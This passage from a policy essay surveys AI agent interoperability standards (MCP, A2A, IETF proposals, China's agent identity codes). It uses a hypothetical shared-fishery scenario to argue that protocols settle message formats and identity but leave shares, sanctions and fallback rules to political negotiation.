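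- Descriptions of what each agent can do.
- Ways for agents to find one another.
- Interaction between two agents or within a group.
- The use of outside tools.

Agents must verify each other's identity before they interact. The ministry believes MCP and A2A have not produced a consensus and do not fully meet the industry's needs.

These documents are guidance for now. *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026), from SESEC, a project that monitors Chinese standardisation on behalf of European organisations, reports that China plans to make the identity codes mandatory after trials. Standards for auditing agents and for trading between them are to follow. The standards may apply to power grids and farms, since energy and agriculture are among the 19 priority areas in China's May 2026 guidelines on agents, according to the University of Hong Kong's *Chinese AI Agents Guidelines*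 (2026).

SESEC expects China to develop its protocols at home and then propose them to ISO, IEC and the ITU. WAPI took a similar route, but Chinese companies are now involved much earlier. Five of the eight people who presented the IETF proposal in Vienna worked for Huawei, Alibaba or China Mobile. They worked with engineers from Nokia and Cisco, so the proposal did not come from China alone.

ISO and IEC have a joint committee on AI, SC 42. One of its best-known standards defines AI terms, and another describes how an organisation should manage its AI systems. They could help two ministries use the same words and keep similar records, but they don't specify how one government's agent should deal with another's. The ITU also works on AI standards, and in Vienna one participant urged the IETF to build on them.

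### What the protocols fix

The table sorts this work by what it would settle between two agents. It includes two narrower IETF projects that Flanagan describes. Web Bot Auth is developing a way for automated visitors to prove their identity to websites. AI Preferences is developing a way for publishers to state whether AI systems may use their content for purposes such as training.

| Work | Message format | Identity and permissions | Meaning | Decision rules |
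|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | Yes | Access to tools | Descriptions of tools | No |
| A2A | Yes | Login requirements | Descriptions of skills and tasks | No |
| IETF session proposal | Yes | Left to other IETF groups | No | No |
| Web Bot Auth | No | Yes | No | No |
| AI Preferences | Yes | No | Terms for different uses of content | Preferences without enforcement |
| GB/Z 185-2026 | Yes | Yes | Descriptions of abilities | Suspension and revocation of identities |
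| SC 42 | No | No | General AI terms | No |

Standards for AI agents cover message format and identity well, but meaning only in part. Some proposals go further. *Intent-based Agent Interconnection Protocol at Agent Gateway* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes connecting agents according to what they are trying to do, instead of by network address alone. The open-source Agent Network Protocol has a layer where agents can use ordinary language to negotiate how they will communicate, according to The Day After AI's *Agent Network Protocol Emerges as Open-Source Standard for AI Agent Interoperability*. Either might help one fishing system find another and start communicating, but someone who knows fisheries would still have to define "catch".

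### Shares, sanctions and fallback rules

Agents sharing a commons would also need rules for how much each may take, what happens to one that takes more, and what to do if they can't agree. None of the general agent protocols contains such a set of rules, though a few have parts that come close.

The closest provisions for setting shares are limits on a single agent. A company can restrict which tools its agent uses, and some individual proposals would let agents signal and enforce a resource budget. A 35-ton budget would limit System B, but it would not make A's and B's budgets add up to 50 tons. China's planned standards for trading between agents might come closer, if they cover how agents trade rights to a limited resource.

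AI Preferences is the only project in the table that deals with what outsiders may take from something they did not create. It does not cover enforcement, and it can't show whether an AI system respected a publisher's wishes. It would not have stopped the crawlers that knocked small code-hosting websites offline.

China's identity system offers something like a sanction, because a provider can suspend or revoke an agent's identity. But the ministry's description of the documents doesn't mention a scale of offences, and a neighbouring country would have no say in the decision. Revocation also applies to the agent, so a ministry that lost one agent could register another. At the Vienna meeting, a participant said that an audit is useful only if it identifies who was responsible for an agent's actions, but that login credentials expire and don't name a lasting owner. The IETF held a separate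 exploratory session on auditing in November 2026.

Existing fallback rules deal with technical failures. Engineers in Vienna discussed how an agent should recover from a lost connection, and how a traveller could cancel a hotel but keep the flight. But if A and B cancel their conversation because they can't agree on shares, each still follows its own rule, and the total catch from the lake is 60 tons.

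The Agentic AI Foundation's *Notation for the Human-Agent Symphony* describes the Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol, which provides a written form for approvals, overrides and handovers between people and agents. Two ministries could use such a record to show who approved a catch of 35 tons, but not to determine whether that amount was acceptable.

Standards for AI agents largely lack decision rules, but this is not necessarily an oversight, because a protocol used for booking hotels as well as dividing fish can't contain a harvest limit. Standards for a single shared resource, such as those for collision avoidance and congestion control, do contain decision rules. Rules on shares and penalties are therefore more likely to come from a fisheries commission than from the IETF, and the commission could use MCP or A2A to carry the messages.

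### Whether a procedure can be neutral

One response to differing values is to standardise only procedures. Ministries that disagree about what a fair share is could still agree to define catch in the same way, announce their plans before fishing and give notice when they update a system. The mackerel parties already do some of this, since they use the same stock assessment when they argue over shares.

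This approach also requires less of each government. A state that would never sign a statement that past catches confer rights may be willing to report its catches every Friday. Every party can also gain from a procedure that prevents misunderstandings, whatever its values.

The main objection is that procedures also help some parties more than others. Büthe and Mattli's survey is good evidence for this, because American and European companies had comparable power behind them and worked under the same international rules, but the rules suited European institutions better, possibly by accident. Companies also usually pay for their own experts to attend ISO and IEC meetings, so rich countries and industry send many more people than poor countries and consumer groups do.

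The rule about technical reasons affects values more directly. It treats every country alike, but favours those whose values are easy to express as measurements. Suppose System C's villages object to a draft because it allows fishing in the spawning month. Their objection counts as technical if they say that fishing then would reduce next year's stock, but the other members can overrule it if the villages say that fishing then would be a desecration.

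A procedure for identifying agents involves a similar choice. China's system depends on providers that allocate codes centrally, which makes agents easier to trace and shut out. Agent Network Protocol lets agents confirm one another's identities without a central authority. A government that wants control over every agent on its territory would probably prefer the Chinese design, while one that distrusts a central registry would probably prefer Agent Network Protocol. Engineers can compare the two for speed and security, but that won't settle who should have the power to revoke an identity.

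Voting and fallback rules affect each party's share. Suppose A and B share the lake with three small fleets, and B's fleet took 70% of past catches. B decides everything if votes are weighted by past catches, but the other four can always outvote B if each ministry has one vote.

With only A and B on the lake, a rule that continues last year's shares if talks fail would give B 35 tons, so B would have no reason to accept less in the talks. A rule that splits the catch equally would give each 25 tons, so A would have no reason to compromise. Both rules protect the fish by keeping the total catch at 50 tons, but choosing between them means choosing between the two principals' ideas of fairness.

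This objection is much stronger for some procedures than for others. A common definition of catch may give one ministry a little more paperwork, while a fallback rule can move 10 tons a month from one country to another. It therefore seems reasonable for technical experts to settle definitions, message formats and notice of updates, and for governments to negotiate voting rights, penalties and fallback shares openly.

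They might also look for a fallback that favours neither side. If A and B agreed to toss a coin between their two rules whenever talks failed, B could expect 30 tons on average and A 20, each 5 tons less than under its own rule. The lake would stay full either way. But B's principal might object that a claim based on decades of fishing deserves better than even odds, and System C's villages would be unlikely to accept a coin toss over the spawning month.
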